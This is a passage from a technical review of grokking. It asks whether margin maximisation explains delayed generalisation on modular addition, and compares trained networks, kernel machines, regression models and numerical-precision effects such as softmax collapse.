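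These explanations predict different proportions for the frequencies. If 512 neurons settle independently on 11 frequencies, the number per frequency should vary by about 14% from chance alone. In the L2,3 maximum-margin solution for separate input vectors, every frequency has exactly the same share of the cubed norms. In a network that meets the theorem's conditions, shares that became more equal late in training would support the margin view, while shares that kept their early differences would support the path view.

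The reply also depends on training ending near the maximum margin. In the two-weight example without weight decay, training could end at half the maximum margin, and only the path explains that outcome.

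## Do trained networks match the maximum-margin solution?

Under the conditions of the theorems, trained networks come very close to the maximum-margin solution. Morwani and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training a quadratic network with 500 neurons on all 5,041 pairs for p = 71. They used gradient descent with a penalty of strength 10⁻⁴ on the L2,3 norm. Because the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2.

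Each neuron's share of Fourier power at its strongest frequency (counting k and p − k together) varied randomly at the start of training and was almost exactly 1 at the end. The normalised margin levelled off at the predicted value. Edelman and colleagues show the same for p = 23, where the predicted margin is 5.6 times as large.

Morwani and colleagues repeated the test on parities and on the groups of rearrangements of three, four and five objects (S3, S4 and S5). The last column of the table below gives the margin each theorem predicts.

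| Task | Neurons used | Neurons required | Steps | Penalty | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, p = 71 | 500 | 280 | 40,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00046 |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 10 | 40 | 8 | 30,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.607 |
| S3 | 30 | 18 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0236 |
| S4 | 200 | 126 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0021 |
| S5 | 2,000 | 1,190 | 75,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00013 |

In every experiment, the trained network's margin approached the predicted maximum. In the parity network, the strongest neurons had weights of equal size on the four relevant bits and zero weight on the other six. (The appendix describes this network's activation as quadratic, but the figure gives it as the fourth power, which must be correct because a quadratic network cannot solve the task.) In the S5 network, each neuron ended up using one representation, and higher-dimensional representations took more neurons, as in the theorem's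 construction. The ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues, by contrast, mostly used only two representations.

### What these runs test

For modular addition, the penalty and the dataset make the theorem's solution the exact target of the optimisation. Wei and colleagues guarantee a maximum margin only as the penalty goes to zero. Here the global minimum has the maximum margin at any strength that does not shrink the weights to zero:

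1. The cross-entropy loss on a pair is a convex function of the gaps between the right logit and each wrong one. For a given average gap, the mean loss is therefore lowest when all the gaps are equal.
2. A network with L2,3 norm N has an average gap of at most γ*N³.
3. A maximum-margin network of norm N reaches this bound with equal gaps, so no other network of that norm has a lower loss. The penalty only determines N.

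The run therefore tests whether gradient descent finds the global minimum of a loss that favours waves by design. It did, which is informative because gradient descent can stop at a worse solution, as the two-weight example shows. But the run cannot show that networks tend to maximise the L2,3 margin without a penalty on that norm. For the groups, the argument fails because the wrong answers need unequal weights, and the penalty has to be weak.

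The presence of every frequency adds little to this evidence, because 500 neurons randomly assigned to 35 frequencies would almost certainly cover them all, and fairly evenly. The margin is a stricter test because it also depends on the phases and on how much weight each frequency has.

Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network of the same width with a penalty on the Euclidean norm. Its neurons ended with about 90% of their power at one frequency, and they too were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. The weight vectors were jagged, which Edelman and colleagues suspect is due to the ReLU. The theorem gives no maximum margin for this network, so the run shows that similar features form, but not that the margin is as large as possible. For a ReLU network, which has degree 2, the Euclidean norm is the one that lets neurons combine without a penalty, so the run changes the activation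 function but keeps the property of the norm that the proof depends on.

### Why transformers use few frequencies

Transformers depart from the theorem more clearly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 and found that they turn addition into rotation about a circle. A maximum-margin quadratic network would use all 56 frequencies available at this modulus, but according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the transformers used between three and eight.

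In the same 2025 paper, networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned nearly all the possible frequencies, about half as many as the modulus. Adding a trainable embedding, which maps each number to 128 learned values, reduced the count to a handful for moduli from 59 to 66. Adding more layers had the same effect. A transformer has an embedding, so attention is not needed to explain why it learns few frequencies. The paper does not explain why the embedding has this effect.

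Each frequency needs two entries, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so 128 entries can hold every frequency at these moduli, and lack of room doesn't explain the small count. The neurons' frequencies also can't be independent of each other, since a wide network would then cover them all. With one-hot inputs, each neuron has its own input weights, but with an embedding, all the neurons read from the same table, so a frequency missing from the table is unavailable to all of them. The small count is therefore as much of a problem for the lottery account of He and colleagues as for the margin theorem, if either is applied to these networks unchanged.

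The norm may explain this. An embedding adds a second matrix that multiplies the first-layer weights. Weight decay on two multiplied matrices acts like a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, the effect that helped Lyu and colleagues' model fill in a multiplication table. Each frequency in the product takes up two singular values. If the product's total squared size is fixed and the frequencies share it equally, the penalty grows with the square root of their number, so it is about 2.6 times as large for 35 frequencies as for five. A few well-chosen frequencies could then give a larger normalised margin than the full set. This would also fit the calculation for the quadratic network at p = 71, where seven frequencies beat all 35 under the Euclidean norm. The explanation is still a conjecture, but it could be tested by removing weight decay from the embedding, which should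 increase the number of frequencies.

Local optima probably matter as well. If the normalised margin depends on the number of frequencies, runs with the same settings that end with different numbers of frequencies cannot all have reached the maximum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes single-frequency networks as poor local minima and found them only at the edge of its search over training settings. It also reports larger average margins for networks with more frequencies, but this is weaker evidence because it describes no correction for the weight norm.

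### What different architectures have in common

Trained networks match the theorem's description of single neurons much better than its list of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* models each neuron as having a single frequency and meeting the theorem's phase condition. In networks with one to four layers and no attention, replacing the neurons with fitted waves of this kind left test accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the first layer fitted equally well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

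The paper interprets these neurons as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders of a number modulo 7 and modulo 13, for instance, together determine it modulo 91. A wave of frequency 11 on 66 residues has the same value on all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so it gives partial information about the number. On 67 residues the wave doesn't repeat exactly every 6 places, but moving 6 places changes its phase by only 1/67 of a turn. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and 61 therefore get similar values, and the neuron picks out an approximate group of candidates. Combining several frequencies narrows the candidates to one answer.

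This reading covers both the clock and the pizza, two circuits that earlier work on transformers had treated as different algorithms. The unification is loose, though, because any sinusoidal neuron fits the definition, as stated in the paper's proof. The stronger evidence is that the neurons are close to sinusoidal.

The reading also explains why a few frequencies are enough. For a modulus of 113, the paper estimates that about five random frequencies have an even chance of putting the right answer ahead by at least 16% of the largest possible lead. The paper notes that this result depends considerably on the chosen probability and lead, so the agreement with three to eight is only rough. The estimate also doesn't show that five frequencies maximise the margin, because a clear lead doesn't require the largest margin.

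### The dispute over Gromov's weights

Gromov claimed in 2023 that ordinary training finds, at least approximately, a solution that can be written down in advance. In this solution, each neuron has one frequency, and its phases are random apart from a condition that all neurons meet.

Gromov's evidence comes mainly from quadratic networks trained with a squared loss. One run trained on 49% of the table for p = 97, using plain gradient descent without regularisation. The trained phases approximately met the condition, more closely with AdamW than with gradient descent. The power in the trained weights was less concentrated on single frequencies than in the written solution, a gap that Gromov attributes to noise and that shrank with more data and longer training. The trained phases also depended on one another, which helped these networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the written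 solution needs.

Mohamadi and colleagues dispute the claim in a footnote, saying gradient descent did not seem to find this solution in their experience. They give no measurements there, so it is unclear whether their networks lacked pure waves, the phase condition or only the exact weights. Their settings also differed from Gromov's, for example in the starting weights and the penalty on the largest weight. Both reports could be accurate. Gromov's figures rule out an exact match, and the footnote does not contradict an approximate one.

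Even an exact match would not give the maximum margin if the phases were random. The unwanted terms would cancel only approximately, so some pairs would have smaller margins than others, and the shortfall shrinks only as one over the square root of the width. The networks of Morwani and colleagues have the maximum margin because their phases cancel these terms completely.

Gromov's runs are also weak evidence for the margin view because they use a squared loss. The target output is 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else, and this pattern contains every frequency with the same amplitude. A network that fits this target closely on the whole table therefore needs all the frequencies, whether or not training favours a large margin.

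### Maximum-margin weights on part of the table

Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers only the complete table, so it does not apply to runs in which grokking occurs. Gromov's runs show that trained networks also form waves on incomplete tables, but the proof does not extend to this case because it relies on symmetries that a random training set lacks.

Comparing particular networks still gives some information. The theorem's wave network has a margin of γ* on every pair, so it keeps that margin on any subset, and the maximum for a subset cannot be lower. The memorising network, however, needs neurons only for the pairs in the training set. With n training pairs, its normalised margin under the L2,3 norm rises to 0.385/n, which is larger than γ* when

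n < √2 · √p (p − 1)

| p | The memorising network wins below | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 834 pairs | 17% |
| 97 | 1,337 pairs | 14% |
| 113 | 1,684 pairs | 13% |

Below these sizes, the theorem's network is not the maximum-margin solution for the training set. Above them, it has a larger margin than this memorising network, but a third network might have a larger margin than both. The calculation agrees with the claim of Varma and colleagues that memorisation becomes less efficient with each new example. The crossing point for p = 113 falls within the range of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs where they looked for partial generalisation, but that may be a coincidence, since they used transformers and AdamW. The crossing point depends heavily on the norm. Under the Euclidean norm at p = 71, the memorising network has a larger margin than the seven-frequency network only below about 330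 pairs.

For incomplete tables, the p^(5/3) theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues shows that weights with a large margin generalise, but it does not show that those weights are Fourier features.

Perfect accuracy on the complete table does not imply waves either, since the memorising network achieves it without them. To conclude from Morwani and colleagues' proof that a network consists of waves, we need its margin on the complete table to be close to γ*. A network trained on part of the table generalises if its margin on the unseen pairs is positive, however small. To connect the two results, a proof would have to show that maximising the margin on a random training set also produces a nearly maximal margin on the pairs left out.

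### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be the normalised margin of networks trained on incomplete tables. In experiments on such tables, Mohamadi and colleagues tracked the largest weight as p grew, and Gromov tracked how concentrated the Fourier power was. Neither quantity measures how close a network is to the maximum margin.

Researchers could compute a trained network's margin on the training pairs under the L2,3 norm, the Euclidean norm and the largest absolute weight, and compare each value with the best known value for the same pairs and architecture. For quadratic networks, the candidates include the theorem's wave network, networks with fewer frequencies, the memorising network and the best result of maximising the margin directly from many starting points. The true maximum would remain unknown, but a trained network that has stopped improving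 and has a clearly smaller margin than at least one candidate is not a maximum-margin solution in that norm. If trained networks matched the best candidate in one norm and fell short in the others, the comparison would also show which norm training favours. Computing the margin on the complete table as well would show whether the proof that the solution must use waves comes close to applying.

For networks with an embedding, the test is to add neurons and embedding entries for a missing frequency, continue training, and compare the normalised margins before and after. A larger margin with the extra frequency would mean that the original network had stopped at a local optimum. If training removed the frequency again and the margin recovered, that would mean the norm favours solutions with few frequencies.

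The clearest way to test whether the norm or the starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses is to train a quadratic network with one-hot inputs on the complete table for p = 71, using weak ordinary weight decay. Seven frequencies can give this network a Euclidean margin 1.67 times as large as an even mix of all 35. If training reduces the number of frequencies, the choice of norm explains the reduction. If the network still uses all 35 in nearly equal shares after its margin has stopped rising, its margin is far below the maximum, and the random starting weights become the better explanation for which frequencies it uses.

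## Can generalisation be delayed without margin maximisation?

Several kinds of model generalise late without a growing margin. Some solve regression problems, which have no margin because the output is a number rather than a class. One learns modular addition without gradient descent. Defenders of the margin view can reply that regression has a close counterpart to the maximum margin, the smallest weights that fit the data. This reply applies well to some of these cases but only nominally to others.

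### A kernel method that groks modular addition

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used a recursive feature machine (RFM), which alternates between fitting a kernel predictor and revising its features. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each input x is again a pair of one-hot vectors joined end to end, and the simpler of their two kernels is

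k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

The 2p × 2p matrix M determines how much each combination of input entries counts towards the similarity. It starts as the identity matrix, and each round then has three steps:

1. Fit the training data. The score of each answer is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs. Solving a system of linear equations gives the weights for which every training label comes out exactly, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.
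2. Average the gradients. At every training input, compute how sensitive each score is to each of the 2p input entries, and multiply these sensitivities in pairs (an outer product). The average over the training set is a matrix G, with large entries where two input entries matter together.
3. Replace M with the square root of G, and start again.

In the first round, two pairs have a similarity of 4 if they are identical, 1 if they share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. The score for an unseen pair (a, b) therefore depends only on training pairs that share a or b. None of these has the answer a + b, because every answer appears once in each row and column of the addition table. The right answer gets a lower score than most wrong ones, so test accuracy starts near zero.

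With p = 59, the test loss began to fall around round 10, and test accuracy reached 100% a few rounds later. With p = 61, in runs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, test loss and accuracy did not change for the first eight of 30 rounds, then improved sharply. The loss on the right answer's score alone showed the same pattern, so averaging over 61 answers was not hiding steady progress.

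The features did improve steadily. The two blocks of M that link a with b became circulant, meaning each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers modulo p. For multiplication and division, the pattern appears only after a suitable reordering of the residues. During the first ten rounds, their departure from this pattern shrank almost linearly.

Circulant blocks help because they make the kernel larger, on average, for pairs that have the same answer. If g gives each entry as a function of the difference between its row and column indices, the similarity of (a, b) and (a′, b′) contains g(a′ − b) + g(a − b′). The two differences are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. Squaring the sum produces the product of the two terms, which is larger on average when the differences are equal.

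Almost any g works. A standard Gaussian kernel with random circulant features outperformed the RFM, which had to learn its features. When Mallinar and colleagues trained neural networks on 17.5% of the table, those given inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs and with little delay, while those given plain one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000. A random circulant matrix mixes all frequencies at unequal strengths, so generalisation here does not require selecting a few frequencies, or weighting them all equally as the maximum-margin solution does.

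Growth of the training margin cannot explain the RFM's delayed generalisation. The RFM fits the labels exactly in every round, so the margin on every training pair is always 1.

Mallinar and colleagues argue that no general explanation of grokking can rest on the size of the weights, on circuit efficiency or on a switch from the kernel regime to the rich regime, since the RFM groks without them. This is right about a general explanation, but networks may grok for a different reason than the RFM does, and the paper's own experiments are consistent with this. In some network runs on addition modulo 61, training without regularisation failed to generalise, while weight decay or a penalty on the trace of G led to grokking.

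### Regression without weight decay

The regression experiment of Kumar and colleagues, from 2023, stays closer to ordinary training. Each input x has D independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/D, and the target ½(β·x)² depends on a single direction β. The network averages N neurons and multiplies the result by an output scale α:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ [wᵢ·x + (ε/2)(wᵢ·x)²]

Training is plain gradient descent on the squared loss. At the start, the network's features include linear and quadratic functions of x, but gradient descent fits the linear ones D/(2ε²) times as fast, which is 50 times for D = 100 and ε = 1. (The paper prints ε instead of ε², but its formula for the kernel gives ε².) The network therefore first fits the training data with a linear function, which is useless for a purely quadratic target, and the test loss rises. The test loss falls only once the neurons' weights have turned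 towards β.

A long delay depends on these conditions:

- The starting features suit the target badly, which here means a small ε.
- The number of training examples is well above D but well below D². With fewer, the network never generalises, and with far more, training and test loss fall together. For D = 100, the window lies between the order of a hundred and the order of ten thousand examples.
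- The output scale α is large, which keeps the network in the kernel regime for longer.

With the starting weights unchanged, raising α lengthened the delay, which disappeared when α was lowered. In the limit of infinite α, the network stays in the kernel regime and never generalises well. Multiplying the starting weights by σ had the same effect as multiplying α by σ², so Kumar and colleagues attribute the effect of a large starting norm to slower feature learning. Lowering α to 0.15 also eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW and cross-entropy. *Position* (2025) accordingly describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

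None of the regression runs used weight decay, and the weight norm rose. With one common correction it has to. Kumar and colleagues advise subtracting the network's starting output from its predictions when α is large. A corrected network that matches the target everywhere must satisfy

M = M₀ + ββᵀ/(αε)

where M is now the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the neurons and M₀ is its starting value. The squared weight norm is N times the sum of M's diagonal entries, and the added term makes that sum larger. Any explanation that needs the norm to fall below its starting value is therefore wrong for this model.

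On modular addition with p = 23, a network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on 90% of the pairs with a squared loss and no weight decay, also generalised late while its norm grew. This is hard to reconcile with the margin view, even on a task it is meant to explain. Once such a network fits its targets of 1 and 0, its training margins all stay close to 1, so a rising norm *lowers* the normalised margin. The argument is not conclusive, because a few badly fitted pairs could still have growing margins when the average loss is low, and the paper does not report the margins.

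### A linear model with fixed features

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies a setting without feature learning. Gradient descent on the squared error trains a "student" weight vector S to match a "teacher" vector T on Gaussian inputs. A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold, such as 0.001.

The delay follows from a short calculation. Split the error S − T into perpendicular directions, and let ν be the average squared size of the training inputs along one of them. (These directions are the eigenvectors of the training inputs' covariance matrix.) With learning rate η, an error d along that direction shrinks like e^(−2ηνt). It adds νd² to the training loss but d² to the test loss, because new inputs have an average squared size of 1 in every direction. Directions that the training set happens to cover thinly are therefore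 slow to learn and barely visible in the training loss. Late in training only the smallest ν matters. The test loss is then 1/ν times the training loss, both shrink like e^(−4ηνt), and the test loss reaches any given level later by

ln(1/ν) / (4ην)

If r is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, the smallest ν is about (1 − √r)² when r is below 1. Solving the late-time formulas of Levi and colleagues for a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001 gives these approximate times:

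| r | Smallest ν | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Test accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 730 steps | 1,160 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 2,400 steps | 23,000 steps |

(The short formula gives delays of about 720 and 56,000 steps. It is too long here because several slow directions still contribute at this threshold, and it becomes accurate only for much stricter ones.)

Test accuracy jumps when the smoothly falling test loss crosses a threshold, without any sudden change in the model. Levi and colleagues therefore call grokking in this setting an artefact of how accuracy is defined. This explanation does not apply to the RFM, because its test loss also stayed flat for several rounds.

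When r is above 1, the training inputs don't cover some directions, so errors in those directions never shrink. For r = 1.5, a third of the initial test loss remains. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports that irrelevant input dimensions can widen the gap between training and test performance, and that grokking also occurs in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a probabilistic kernel method.

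### The smallest weights that fit the data

The regression counterpart of the maximum-margin problem is to find the smallest weights that reproduce every label, rather than the smallest that give every example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and colleagues' regression theorem leads to this problem, and later work arrives at it under broader conditions.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) analyse gradient flow as the weight decay λ tends to zero. They prove that the weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay and settle on a set of minima of the training loss. At times of order 1/λ, the weights move along this set in the direction that reduces their Euclidean norm fastest. Their final position approaches the KKT points of the problem of minimising the norm on that set. Unlike Lyu and colleagues' theorem, this result doesn't require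 a homogeneous network or large initial weights, but it does require a smooth loss, minima that form a smooth surface, and a path that stays bounded without weight decay. The last condition excludes cross-entropy on separable data, where the weights grow without bound.

In one experiment, the task was to complete a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. The training loss was close to zero by about time 1. From around time 100, all but three singular values shrank, and by about time 10,000 the completed matrix matched the true one.

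Musat explains the slide geometrically. Close to the zero-loss set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set, so it holds the weights near the set while weight decay moves them along it. His smallest example is the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach about (0, 2), which fits the training example, within about ten steps. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves them to about (1, 1), where the model can add any two numbers.

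The same run could equally have made generalisation worse. The rule y = 2x₂ gives the example the same label, and if it had been the true rule, the model would have had the right weights after ten steps and then moved away from them. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem alone implies nothing about the test loss.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that all three stages of grokking occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression on fixed features with a squared penalty on the weights: the training error becomes small early, the test error stays large long afterwards, and eventually the test error becomes small too. The proof assumes many features, random starting weights and enough training examples. The delay comes from the part of the starting weights that the training data do not determine. Each step multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the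 learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. Shrinking it to 1% of its starting size therefore takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps, or 460,000 for η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001.

Boursier and colleagues also write that, to the best of their knowledge, regression cannot show grokking without weight decay. The runs of Kumar and Levi are counterexamples if grokking only requires the training loss to fall much earlier than the test loss. If the training loss must first reach zero, the claim holds for gradient descent, because the gradient of the squared loss is then zero and the weights stop changing. In both counterexamples, the weights keep changing because a small training loss remains. The restriction does not apply to the RFM, because it has a separate rule for changing its features.

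### Which cases the reply covers

The reply is at its best in ridge regression and matrix completion. The norm is the ordinary Euclidean one, it falls during the delay, and the solution with the smaller norm is the one that generalises. Ridge regression also shows that late generalisation does not require a change of features. Modular addition probably does require one, given the lower bound on the error of kernels whose features ignore the labels. (Random circulant features get round that bound because somebody chose them with addition in mind.)

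In the linear model of Levi and colleagues with r below 1, only one weight vector fits the training data. It is trivially the solution with the smallest norm, so a preference for small norms cannot cause the delay. With r above 1, many weight vectors fit the data, and weight decay selects the smallest. By Levi and colleagues' formula, this only halves the final test loss, from a third of the initial loss to a sixth when r = 1.5.

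The reply that training finds the smallest weights fits Kumar and colleagues' regression runs worst, because they use no weight decay and the weight norm rises. Replacing the smallest weights with the smallest *change* in the weights doesn't help, because that describes the early kernel solution, which lies close to the initial weights, and the network generalises by moving away from that solution.

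The RFM is harder to classify. In each round it chooses the function with the smallest norm under the current kernel that fits the labels. The kernel then changes, so the rounds together may not minimise any single norm. In a simplified linear version, they do. One example uses the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has one training example, x = (2, 1) with label 2, and keeps only the diagonal of G. The square root of this diagonal matrix has the entries |w₁| and |w₂|, so the next round minimises w₁²/|old w₁| + w₂²/|old w₂| among the weights that fit.

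| Round | w₁ | w₂ | Training error | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.03 |

The weights approach (1, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, although that sum does not appear in any step. A similar hidden norm might exist for modular addition, but the argument does not carry over directly because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, while those of the quadratic and Gaussian kernel predictors vary with the input. Mallinar and colleagues do not identify a norm that falls from round to round. They call the work on margins promising but say it has not yet revealed the general principle.

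Almost any solution minimises *some* measure of size if one can choose the measure afterwards. The reply therefore excludes nothing unless its defenders name the norm in advance and show that it falls while the test loss is still flat. Even then, the fall might accompany generalisation without causing it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considers the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation still unclear. The RFM would be a good place to test for one, because its training loss is zero throughout and cannot confuse the result. If a norm chosen beforehand fell steadily over the first eight rounds, and an RFM altered to hold that norm constant never generalised, the results would support the smallest-norm account, because either could have gone against it.

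## Does the growth of the margin set the time of generalisation?

If margin growth sets the time of generalisation, test accuracy should rise when the normalised margin on the training pairs reaches a certain level, and anything that speeds up this margin's growth should make the rise happen earlier. However, a larger training margin does not necessarily raise test accuracy, which depends on the margins of the unseen pairs. The network classifies an unseen pair correctly once that pair's margin passes zero, so a slow improvement in these margins can produce a sudden jump in accuracy.

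### Progress before the jump

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues looked for this slow improvement in transformers trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The networks fitted the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs. The main network ended up relying on five frequencies, so the researchers could go back and measure how much earlier versions of it had relied on them. They used two measures:

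- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every frequency except those five. It falls as the waves become able to give the answers on their own.
- Excluded loss is the loss after deleting only those five. It shows how well the network does without its main waves, which early in training means by memorising.

Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation (in which the network builds the wave mechanism) and clean-up (in which weight decay removes the memorised parts). Test accuracy jumps during clean-up, after the mechanism has formed.

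A rising normalised margin would fit all three phases. During memorisation, the training margins go from negative to positive. In the other two phases, the network switches to a way of producing its training logits that needs a smaller weight norm. If the norm of a degree-3 network falls by 20% while the raw margin stays the same, the normalised margin nearly doubles.

A simple model shows how test accuracy can jump without any change in the training margin. Suppose the waves add w to the margin of every pair, while the memorised part adds m on training pairs and subtracts up to m on unseen ones. If w rises from 1 to 9 while m falls from 9 to 1, the training margin stays at 10, but the worst unseen margin rises from −8 to 8, passing zero halfway. The normalised margin also rises if waves require less norm than memorisation, but nothing special happens to it at the halfway point. The weight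 norm is no better a marker of the jump, since in the three-stage run of He and colleagues most of the improvement on the test set came before the norm began to fall.

### Why the rise is gradual without weight decay

Without weight decay, the network of Lyu and colleagues generalised gradually instead of in a sharp jump. Slow margin growth explains this. The normalised margin depends only on the direction of the weights, and Lyu and Li's rates limit how fast that direction can change once the network has fitted its data:

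1. The gradient of each margin grows with the norm at most like ‖θ‖^(L−1), where L is the degree of the network. The total weight of the examples in the gradient is equal to the loss, so the weights move at a speed of at most a constant times loss × ‖θ‖^(L−1).
2. Dividing by the norm gives the fastest possible turning speed, a constant times loss × ‖θ‖^(L−2).
3. After training time T, the loss is of order 1/(T (log T)^(2−2/L)) and the norm of order (log T)^(1/L). The turning speed is then at most of order 1/(T log T), whatever the degree.

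Adding this up from time T₁ to T₂ bounds the total turn by a constant times log(log T₂ / log T₁). The bound is therefore the same from time a thousand to a million as from a million to a trillion. A change that needs a substantial turn takes multiples of the training time so far. With weight decay, the loss stops falling before the gradient vanishes, and the weights keep changing on a time scale of about 1/λ.

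This agrees with the margin account, but the argument depends only on the shrinking gradient. Any theory in which the weights have to change direction predicts the same gradual rise, including one in which waves form along the path of gradient descent for reasons unrelated to the margin. Lyu and colleagues name a drift towards flatter regions of the loss surface as another bias that could produce late generalisation, though again perhaps less sharply than weight decay does.

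### When rounding errors stop training

Lyu and colleagues saw grokking without regularisation, but Nanda and colleagues did not. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace such failures to computer arithmetic.

The softmax sums the exponentials of all the logits to compute the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right logit is far enough ahead, rounding therefore removes the wrong answers' contribution to the sum. The computed loss and the gradient on the right logit are then exactly zero, although small gradients on the wrong logits remain. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) put the lead at which this happens at 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. They measure the lead over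 the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong logits, which is larger than the largest wrong logit. For p = 113, if all 112 wrong logits are equal, a lead of 16.6 corresponds to a margin of about 21 over the largest wrong logit.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs, softmax collapse set in before test accuracy had risen. With more data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when collapse began. Collapse began later in 64-bit arithmetic. To check the cause, they removed the gradient on the right answers from epoch 6,000 in a run that was generalising, and generalisation stopped at that point too.

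The logits grow so large because, once a network fits its training data, lengthening all its weights is an easy way to lower the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that updates soon after this point were closely aligned with the weights themselves, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. They tested two remedies:

| Remedy | What it changes | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
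| StableMax | Replaces e^x in the softmax with x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0 | The network trained on 40% of the pairs generalises after a delay, while its weight norm rises |
| ⊥Grad | Removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights | A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 reaches 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no separate period of memorisation |

On addition, ⊥Grad also brought generalisation sooner than the best weight decay setting they tried.

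### Scaling and margin growth

Prieto and colleagues conclude that scaling of the logits explains the delay in generalisation. However, scaling cannot replace margin growth, because it does not change any predictions on training or unseen pairs. It can still lower the loss so far that the rest of the gradient becomes too small to matter.

The margin account would predict the success of ⊥Grad. In Lyu and Li's proof, the smoothed normalised margin is log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L, and the component of motion perpendicular to θ enlarges it. ⊥Grad moves the weights only in this perpendicular direction. With infinitesimal steps, this keeps ‖θ‖ constant, so for a homogeneous network every reduction in the loss raises the margin.

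But ⊥Grad removes the scaling and also keeps the gradient large, because the network can no longer shrink its loss by lengthening its weights. The quicker generalisation could come from faster growth of the margin or from faster formation of features that would have generalised at a smaller margin. Prieto and colleagues report no normalised margins, so their runs cannot separate these two explanations.

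StableMax fits the margin theorems less well. When the right logit is large and positive and the wrong ones are large and negative, multiplying all of them by s divides the StableMax loss by only about s². Training on a loss that falls this slowly need not lead to the maximum margin, even in linear models. The network still generalised late, and its output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. Neither result therefore seems to require convergence to the maximum margin, although the normalised margin may still have grown during training.

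Another of their experiments changed the time of generalisation without changing the loss or the optimiser. Replacing each one-hot vector with a random binary code of length 14 made the training pairs harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy then rose together. A theory of timing therefore has to account for the speed of memorisation as well as what follows it.

### The size of the raw margin

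Barron and colleagues removed the rounding error by rewriting the cross-entropy so that the computer never adds the tiny exponentials to 1. They trained small transformers on half the pairs for p = 31, using AdamW with weight decay. With Adam's stability constant ε at its default of 10⁻⁸, the transformers generalised faster with this exact loss than with the standard one in all five runs. The table gives averages for some of their 32-bit runs. "Partial fix" refers to an earlier method that subtracts the average from the logit gradients.

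| Loss | ε | Final raw margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cross-entropy | 10⁻⁸ | 17.9 | 100.0% |
| Exact cross-entropy | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 99.0% |
| Partial fix | 10⁻¹² | 18.9 | 48.9% |
| StableMax | 10⁻¹² | 5,661 | 95.6% |

Networks with nearly the same raw margin had test accuracies of 100% and 49%, and doubling the raw margin did not improve accuracy. With the exact loss, the optimiser determines the final raw margin. The gradients shrink like e^(−m) as the margin m grows, and once the gradients fall below Adam's ε, its steps start to shrink too. Weight decay then balances the steps at a margin of about log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸.

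These figures show that the growth of the raw training margin does not set the time of generalisation. The growth of the normalised margin might still set it, because the normalised margin can keep rising after the raw margin levels off if the norm keeps falling.

Rounding errors can also undo generalisation. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy under the standard loss reached 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margin reached the limit of 32-bit precision around step 1,250. With the exact loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%. The data, architecture and maximum-margin solution were the same in both cases, so none of these can explain the difference.

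### Generalisation while the training loss barely moves

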